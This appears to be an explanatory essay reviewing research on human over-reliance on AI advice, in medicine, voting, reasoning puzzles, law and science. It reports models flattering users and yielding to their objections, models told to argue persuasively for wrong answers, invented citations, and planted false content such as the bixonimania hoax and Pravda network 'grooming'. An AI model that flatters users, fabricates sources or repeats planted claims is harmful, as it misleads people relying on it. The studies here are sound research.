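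Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. So the drop doesn't necessarily mean that models are especially erratic, but somebody who relies on a model every day is much more likely to get a wrong answer at some point than a good single-try score might suggest.

These numbers don't apply directly to advice on health or law. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five test models had already got it wrong in four tries, so they were looking for weak spots. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but a question about a headache is usually asked in text. Still, users would expect no errors on these questions and would see no reason to ask twice.

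Changing the language of a question can affect accuracy more than rewording it. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked their voting questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. GPT-5.5's share fell by only 7 points, but Muse Spark's fell from 61% to 38%. Texas law is the same in both languages, so a Spanish-speaking voter there had a worse source than her English-speaking neighbor, and neither would have known it. The researchers asked each question only once per model and language, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but a 16-point drop across six models is unlikely to be.

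### What happened when people used the models

Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues tested the models and the people using them on the same ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache.

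The researchers randomly assigned their 1,298 participants to four groups. One group had to consult GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+, while the control group relied on its usual sources. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each person completed at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used those same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a third of the people with a model succeeded (odds of 0.5), the control group's odds were 0.88, a success rate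 of about 47%. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that a patient most needs to rule out.

The models made no clear difference to what people decided to do. Participants chose the right course of action 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing. Most people in every group chose wrongly, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. For the woman with the headache, the result about what to do is the more important one, because she needs to know whether to go to the hospital more than she needs a diagnosis.

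The models themselves were also much weaker here. Even when given the whole scenario, they chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, so a participant who followed a model's advice exactly would still often have been wrong.

### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the losses occurred.

| Model | Relevant condition named, given the full scenario | Relevant condition mentioned in chats with participants | Right course of action, given the full scenario |
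|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 95% of cases when the models were given the full scenario, in about 69% of chats, and in at most 34.5% of participants' final answers. The rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the chats, and by at least another 34 between the chats and the final answers.

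Part of the loss in the conversation occurs because people describe their symptoms incompletely. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

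The models also made mistakes. In two chats, a model gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one chat, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The larger loss came when people chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have produced about 34%, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

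Participants mostly saw a short list with more wrong conditions than right ones and had too little help choosing between them, so it would be unfair to blame them for ignoring good advice. Choosing well takes medical knowledge, and they needed a model because they lacked it. The scoring probably also exaggerates the gap, because a response counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, which favors longer lists, and participants named fewer conditions than the models did. The scoring doesn't explain why the control group did better than the people with a model, since both groups had the same task.

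The participants were also not ill. They were paid £2.25 each to work through cases on a screen. Someone in real pain may describe it more fully and ask more questions, or may be frightened and do both less well.

### Whether newer models would do better

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are more than two years old and far weaker than the models people use now. Bean and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound, but they are unsure whether higher test scores will help real users.

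Their own data give some grounds for that doubt. They took 236 questions that matched their scenarios from a standard medical exam benchmark, and compared each model's score on them with the performance of the people who had used it. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

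Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real participants. When a second model played the patient, the trials produced the right course of action 57.3% of the time and a relevant condition 60.7%, both better than with people. The results also varied unusually little within each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten trials produced the right course of action or none did. This suggests that much of the variation among real participants came from what they wrote and how they read the replies, and a company that tests its product only on simulated patients will miss that variation.

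A better model could nevertheless reduce both of the main losses. It could ask about symptoms the user had left out before suggesting anything, and it could give one clear recommendation instead of several possible diagnoses to choose from. But such progress isn't automatic. The March 2026 audit of symptom descriptions in Japanese still found repeated failures to give urgent advice in urgent cases. A repeat of the experiment today would also partly compare one way of using a model with another, because many people in the control group who searched the web for a symptom would see an AI summary first.

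### Compared with professionals

Doctors wrote the answer key for the test that Bean and colleagues gave to the public, but none took it, so the study can't show how often a family doctor would have been right about the same patients. Bean and colleagues do cite several studies of professionals working with AI. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) found that a model working alone did better on diagnostic problems than physicians, and that physicians who used a model did only marginally better than those who did not. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists reading chest X-rays did no better with AI help than without it, and did worse either way than the AI alone.

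These results suggest that lack of expertise is not the only reason users get poor results from models. Radiologists are experts at reading X-rays, and they still failed to benefit from a tool that was more accurate than they were. The results also show that experts make enough mistakes for a model to outperform them, so a patient who rejects a model because it is sometimes wrong should remember that her doctor also makes mistakes.

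Models compare less well with experts when someone still has to collect the facts. In the simulated psychiatric consultations of *MentalHospital*, human experts interviewed patients better than the best models did. In a written case, someone has already picked out the facts that matter and put them in order. A patient typing at home has to do this herself, and the 16 incomplete first messages suggest how hard it is. So a model may well do better than a doctor on a case that a doctor has written up, but worse than a doctor when a patient describes the same case.

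For voting and news, there is mostly no comparison with people. Researchers graded chatbots but did not put the same questions to election clerks, or have journalists grade ordinary news articles without knowing where the articles came from. A 20% rate of significant accuracy problems would be more informative next to the rate for newspapers or for people passing on news in conversation.

Voters can get better answers from official election websites, where the researchers found most of the answers they counted as correct. These websites are free and available at any hour, unlike a neurologist. A chatbot can help voters find the right page and understand it. But when the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions, the two tools directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

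## Why people accept a model's answer without checking it

People could catch many of a model's mistakes by opening a link or spending a minute on the question themselves, but they mostly don't. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what happens when the answer is wrong. They gave people short reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total and registered their predictions for each one in advance.

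### An assistant secretly set to be right or wrong

The puzzles were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once, and finding the right one takes a little thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

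The chatbot was GPT-4o, built into the survey page. When a participant asked it about a puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could use it as much as they liked, or not at all, and typed their own final answers.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of puzzles with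 faulty advice rose.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's harm. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that simple agreement rates count people who would have given the same answer anyway. That matters here because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one many people think of first. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points when the chatbot was wrong, and people opened the chat on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot made no difference when they left it closed, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points when they opened it. So only about a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would have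 answered correctly without the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave's experiments didn't directly measure how carefully people checked the chatbot's answers. Across the three studies, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and found the right answer in 19.7%, and rejected it but were still wrong in 7.1%. Shaw and Nave count all of the 73.2% as surrender. But in some of those cases, people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, which can easily happen when a puzzle is designed to mislead.

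### How often an assistant has to be right

The same numbers show when having the chatbot helps on average. Suppose it is right a share q of the time and people behave as they did in Study 1. Their expected accuracy, in percent, is

31.5 + q × (71.0 − 31.5).

This is higher than the 45.8% that people achieved alone when

q > (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36.

Access to a chatbot helps on average when the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. A chatbot that is right half the time would raise people's accuracy to about 51%, roughly 5 points higher than when they work alone.

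People could gain from a chatbot that was right less often than they were because they were somewhat selective, rejecting 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw but only 7.3% of the right ones. If they had copied every answer, they would have broken even only when the chatbot matched their own accuracy of 45.8%.

People weren't necessarily justified each time they accepted an answer. Deference is warranted only with good reason to think the source is reliable, and these participants knew nothing about how often this chatbot was right. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 20% of the time, their accuracy would fall to about 39%. They could also have checked the answer easily. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, so anyone who did the addition would have had reason to reject the answer. The woman with a headache can't check her answer this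 way. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly telling her to wait could do far more harm than sending her to the hospital unnecessarily.

Shaw and Nave write that surrender "is not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. Current models would get puzzles like these right almost every time, so someone who knew that would have good reason to defer. The experiments are more informative about questions where models are still unreliable, because people followed wrong answers nearly as readily as right ones.

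### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, 32.6% of them were right, compared with 46.9% of people who had no time limit. When the chatbot was right, people who used it at least twice were right 71.3% of the time even under time pressure, so a good assistant can more than make up for a lack of time. When it was wrong, they were right only 12.1% of the time.

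Time pressure did not clearly make people more dependent on the chatbot. They opened it on 49.9% of puzzles with a 30-second limit and 53.9% without one, and they followed faulty advice about equally often (72.3% and 74.6%). This is a little surprising, because older research summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, leads people to skip checks especially when they have a lot on their minds. But 30 seconds is little time to type a question and read the reply.

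In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

| Group | Right without AI | Right when AI was correct | Right when AI was wrong | Break-even point |
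|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even point rose to 53% for people who received pay and feedback, mainly because they did much better on their own. The better someone does without help, the more accurate an assistant must be to improve their results.

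Study 3 can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, because the same people got both. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the last discussion was about the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

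Participants learned to distrust a bad model only if they were told when it was wrong. When they had received feedback after each of four earlier discussions, a model that had been right every time persuaded 67% of them to give up their correct answer, compared with 21% for a model that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

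Their trust also started high. In a later experiment, a model (GPT-5) persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first discussion, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues had told the models to be as persuasive as possible, an instruction ordinary assistants don't get, so the rates may be higher than in everyday use. But the instructions in the first experiment warned participants that the adviser might be wrong, and the adviser was still very persuasive.

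Access to AI advice can make people less willing to say that they don't know an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let them answer "I don't know". The researchers chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people chose "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and only 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

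The researchers then offered some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. With reminders before every question, these people asked the AI for advice less often (4.53 times out of six, versus 5.27) and gave more right answers (16%, versus 11%). They still said "I don't know" only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people with the same stakes but no AI.

When the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, a person should answer only if she is more than 50% likely to be right, under the scoring rule in the previous section. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. That was high enough to justify answering, but far higher than their accuracy warranted.

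Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who accepted the chatbot's answers weren't sensibly relying on a good tool, because it was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and details from films seem like something a chatbot would know. The researchers also checked newer models, including GPT-5.5, which often got all but the hardest question right. The experiments show how easily people can accept an available answer instead of saying "I don't know", but they show less clearly that the participants were being unreasonable.

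The effect occurs even when people don't choose to ask for advice. When the advice appeared on the screen automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and no money was at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

Feedback seems to be the more useful remedy, but in everyday life it is seldom as quick or clear. If the woman's headache is gone by morning, she still doesn't know whether the model was right to tell her to wait or she was lucky. An error in tax advice may take years to surface. Without quick, clear feedback, it is also hard to judge a model by its track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence about an expert.

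### Confident wording and length

Someone who can't check an answer may have to judge it by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it assigns to an answer and is normally hidden from users. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers scaled the model's probabilities for the four options to add up to 1. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In the paper's illustration, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, while the reader gives it 0.95.

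Two measures compare readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is how much less closely readers' confidence matches the accuracy of the answers than the model's does. The discrimination gap is how much worse readers are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps can exist because the model's explanation leaves out some of the information in its probabilities.

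In one study, 301 participants judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. They tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, participants' confidence moved closer to the model's, and they got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

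The models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time on these questions, so people used to better answers would naturally have overestimated them. The finding that honest wording helped is more useful, because a developer can have a model express doubt when its confidence is low, as long as that confidence is reasonably well calibrated.

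In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw says that AI "speaks with confidence" and "carries few markers of doubt". Human experts more often qualify their advice, which prompts people to think about it. Length may also have contributed to the models' advantage in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where a typical message was 237 characters long from a model and 56 from a human adviser. But the models and advisers also differed in knowledge and style, so the experiment can't show how much length mattered.

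People have similar trouble judging medical answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a model had generated the rest, which physicians had rated as high or low in accuracy. Participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. Reading short online replies differs from seeing a doctor, but someone with symptoms probably couldn't tell from the text alone which answer was dangerous.

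### Reasons, reasoning steps and links

Many models now show something that looks like reasoning before they answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes people more likely to defer, because it looks like a person thinking a problem through. Users often see a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analyzing". Even the full text doesn't always reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Lack and colleagues also cite research in which an explanation with random content still increased people's trust. They want developers and teachers to discourage people from asking models for their reasons.

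Lack and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment on reasoning displays, and they say that such displays don't necessarily increase deference. The closest experimental evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who compared full conversations with a single line naming an answer as correct. After a conversation, 42% of people were persuaded to give up a right answer, compared with 17% after the single line, so argument can make a wrong answer more convincing.

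But reasons also helped people recognize right answers. In earlier discussions without feedback, the model persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. With the single line, the rates were 25% and 32%, so people could not tell true answers from false ones. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues (2026) similarly found that people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice from AI. Hiding the reasons would make models less persuasive, but it would also make mistakes harder to spot.

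Reasons help most when people already know something about the question. The 81% and 48% come from questions on which participants felt very sure of their own answers. When they felt unsure, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a wrong answer. People who ask a model because they know little about a subject are therefore likely to get less help from its reasons.

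Links to sources are more promising in principle. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews several experiments on explanations, sources and warnings. In one experiment of this kind, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on wrong answers. A source gives the reader something independent to compare the answer with, whereas an explanation comes from the same model. However, a source helps only if it supports the claim and the reader opens it, and readers rarely open sources.

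### Sycophancy

People have little reason to check an answer that agrees with them, so sycophancy makes false beliefs harder to correct. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traces sycophancy partly to training, in which human raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one.

*Tailored to you* reports that Cheng and colleagues (2026) found models' advice more sycophantic than advice from people. They also found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends, yet rated its replies as better and trusted it more. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the advice was good, and a company that trains its model on user ratings may make the problem worse.

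Flattery also helps models persuade people. Jones and colleagues found that flattering the participant was the persuasive strategy most associated with success in their transcripts. Noticing the flattery may not protect people much. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people judged models more sycophantic than human advisers, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing.

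A user can also mislead the model. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability problems that included a suggested wrong answer. The suggestion misled the models most when it came with a plausible justification. If someone who has read about migraines makes a persuasive but mistaken case that she has one, the model could therefore repeat her mistake, and she could take its answer as independent confirmation.

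Users sometimes check an answer by disagreeing with it. Alnasser and colleagues tested 14 models with 2,310 scripted scenarios in which a user objects to an answer, for example by calling it baseless. The models apologized, praised the objection or otherwise validated the user in 85% of their replies. But they kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. More than half of the apologies came with an unchanged claim.

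Models are often more agreeable in tone than in substance. They also differ greatly in how often they back down. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, compared with 40% for a small DeepSeek model. When users challenged health advice, the models referred them to a doctor or another outside authority in 57% of replies. These rates don't measure how often the models were right to hold firm, because that depends on whether the first answer was correct.

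Disagreeing with a model is a weak test of its answer. A user who calls the answer wrong without giving a reason adds no information about the subject. Depending on how readily the model agrees with users, it may then drop a right answer or repeat a wrong one. Asking for a source, or for what would make the answer wrong, at least gives the user something to check.

### People who ignore good advice

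There is also a long line of research in which people take too little advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) summarizes studies showing that people often change their first judgment only partly after hearing from an adviser. Researchers can measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a woman thinks a repair will cost $300, a model estimates $400, and she settles on $330. She has moved $30 of the $100 toward the model's estimate, so she has given it a weight of 0.3. If the model is much more accurate than she is, that weight is too low. The same paper describes algorithm aversion, where people use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. This can be sensible, as it was for the people who learned to distrust a bad adviser, but it can also lead people to abandon a program that is still better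 than they are.

Study 1 also contains evidence of underuse. When the chatbot was set to be right, participants could have solved every puzzle by copying its answers, but they solved only 71.0%. That 29-point shortfall is about twice the 14.3 points they lost when the chatbot was wrong. They didn't know how good the chatbot was, and some may have enjoyed solving the puzzles themselves. Still, the main reason for the shortfall is that people didn't open the chat on nearly half of the puzzles, so they weren't deferring to AI in general. The radiologists in the previous section, who did no better with a more accurate tool, may also have given it too little weight.

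People differ a great deal in how much they rely on a model. In Study 1, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following faulty advice, while those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. An average follow rate is therefore a poor guide to how any one user will behave.

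One possible reason the results conflict is that in many advice studies people commit to an answer before they see the advice, which gives them something to compare it with, while Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot first. But participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also answered first, and many were still persuaded. Initial confidence had a clearer effect. In the experiment with the single-line hints, each extra 10 points of confidence reduced the odds of being persuaded by about a quarter.

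The follow-up studies support parts of Shaw and Nave's account without repeating their experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that wrong AI advice made people less accurate and more confident, but they used film questions instead of reasoning puzzles. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they used only one kind of task, in a controlled setting, and did not follow people over time. Most of their participants had little reason to try hard. Pay and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, so a person deciding whether to go to the hospital may well be more careful than most participants were.

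Trusting an adviser also doesn't always change what people do. Maier and colleagues had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbot more highly than the human adviser, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. A donation depends partly on personal values, so people have less reason to defer about it than about a headache. *Tailored to you* cites other research in which people reported following AI advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. That research is closer to the medical case, but it relies on self-reports.

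## How false claims get into model answers and spread from them

A language model can make a false claim look better supported than it did in the original source. Someone publishes the claim, and it ends up in a model's training data or web search results. The model repeats it in new words, often without the details that would have made a reader suspicious. Some people believe the answer, and a few republish it where other people and later models can find it.

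### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. Its supposed symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids after too much time at a screen. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before review) about it. In Scientific American's interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted to show her students where models get their information.

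Anyone who read the preprints could have spotted the hoax. The main author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up.

Several popular chatbots still described bixonimania as real. When Osmanovic Thunström typed in the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled out the likelier causes and mentioned screens and blue light, so someone with red eyes who asked a single question would probably never have heard of it. But anyone who got that far saw a plausible name among real conditions, without the references to a Lying Loser and a starship that could have revealed the hoax.

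Three researchers at an institute in India then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted the paper after the hoax came out, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made models more likely to treat the condition as real. That is plausible, because the condition now had a peer-reviewed source, but she had no comparison that could show it. She also did not measure how many people believed a chatbot's suggestion, and it is unclear whether the three researchers found the preprints through a model.

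Bixonimania was an easy case because nobody else had ever used the word, so no other page contradicted the team's four. Researchers use the term "data void" for a question on which so little reliable text exists that a few planted or poor pages can determine the answer. Doctors and health services have published a great many pages about headaches, so the woman with the headache is better protected from false claims than someone asking about a rare condition or a new drug. Publicity can fill a void, so a chatbot that searches for bixonimania now should find articles about the hoax.

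### References that do not exist

Models also produce false claims of their own, and invented references are the easiest kind to count. *GhostCite* (2026) explains how a model combines author names, journals and technical terms common in a field into a reference to something nobody wrote. References follow a rigid format, so the result looks like a real one. Academic papers contained wrong and even nonexistent references long before chatbots, so a missing source doesn't prove that someone used AI.

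The best-known legal case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented. In June 2023 the judge attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the main databases of American case law, still took in the full text of the fake decision and added links from it to other fake cases. Their software had processed the text like any other decision, despite the watermark. Within a few days both companies replaced the text with a picture of it and added disclaimers. Only one other court has cited "Varghese" since, and it did so to describe the danger of invented cases.

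Such cases have become common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher profiled in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026). The total roughly tripled in under ten months, although part of the rise may come from judges looking harder, and the database omits fabrications that nobody caught.

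UNC Law Library reports that in about 60% of the US cases, the person who filed the invented material had no lawyer. Without a chatbot, some of these people might have filed a weaker document or given up, but a list of failures doesn't show whether AI helped them on balance. The other 40% of cases involved lawyers, who know how to look up a decision and have a duty to do so. New Mexico's highest court fined one lawyer over a murder appeal that contained police testimony ChatGPT had invented (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

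People can also pick up an invented case without deciding to consult a chatbot. A senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer that appeared during a web search, according to the report that the blogger guestposter (2026) quotes in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

Courts are well placed to catch such errors, because the other side has a strong motive to look up every case. In science, nobody has quite the same motive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases of publications. Some references fail to match for innocent reasons, such as odd formatting. The researchers therefore took the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess above it:

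estimated invented references = unmatched references − unmatched references expected at the old rate.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of peer-reviewed papers from PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for working papers in law and the social sciences. The researchers estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections they studied, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

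This method can't identify which references are fake. But the excess appeared after chatbots did, and it is larger in papers whose wording suggests AI-assisted writing, so models are very probably the main cause. Most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of the references failed to match, which suggests many ordinary authors accepted some of a model's suggestions without looking them up.

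Reviewers seldom catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented ones remained in the published versions. Expertise in AI doesn't seem to prevent the problem either. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that Ansari (2026) examined 100 invented references from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

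Some of the invented works now have entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for research, because other papers cite them. An author who finds such an entry may reasonably conclude that the work exists. Developers also train models on many of the papers that cite these works, so a later model may learn the same false references.

A sentence that cites an invented reference can still be true, and many probably are. Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real paper for a claim it does not make is more common than citing an invented one, and harder to detect. Checking that the paper exists does not reveal the error.

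### The Pravda network and data voids

Some organizations publish false claims partly so that models will pick them up. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, argue in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that the network aims at chatbots more than at human readers. Others call this tactic "grooming".

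Their audit, as described by Daly, a reporter for United24 Media, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 responses, 33.5% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% gave no clear answer, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

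Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a far lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). On one day in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots through their ordinary websites. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three were about widely debunked claims, and five matched obscure details that appeared only in Pravda articles. They asked each chatbot every question eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

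| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 prompts, each asked eight times per chatbot | 15 false claims, each in two styles |
| Responses | 450 | 416 | 180 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.5% | 5% | About 25%, including muddled answers |

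The last column is from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports a newer experiment that NPR ran with NewsGuard on claims from Russia, China and Iran.

Much of the gap between 33.5% and 5% probably comes from the choice of prompts and chatbots. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a propagandist asking for help. Those prompts show how easily someone can misuse a chatbot, but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary person will read. Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, and that it counted answers as disinformation even when they had flagged the claim. NewsGuard's separate figure for answers that debunked a claim suggests that it tried to distinguish them from answers that repeated one, but outsiders can't check how well without the scoring rules. NewsGuard also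 has a commercial interest, since it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims.

The Harvard study's 416 responses are repeated answers to only 13 questions, so a different choice of questions could have changed the 5% considerably. All of these rates also come from questions about known falsehoods, so the share of everyday answers that contain propaganda must be far lower.

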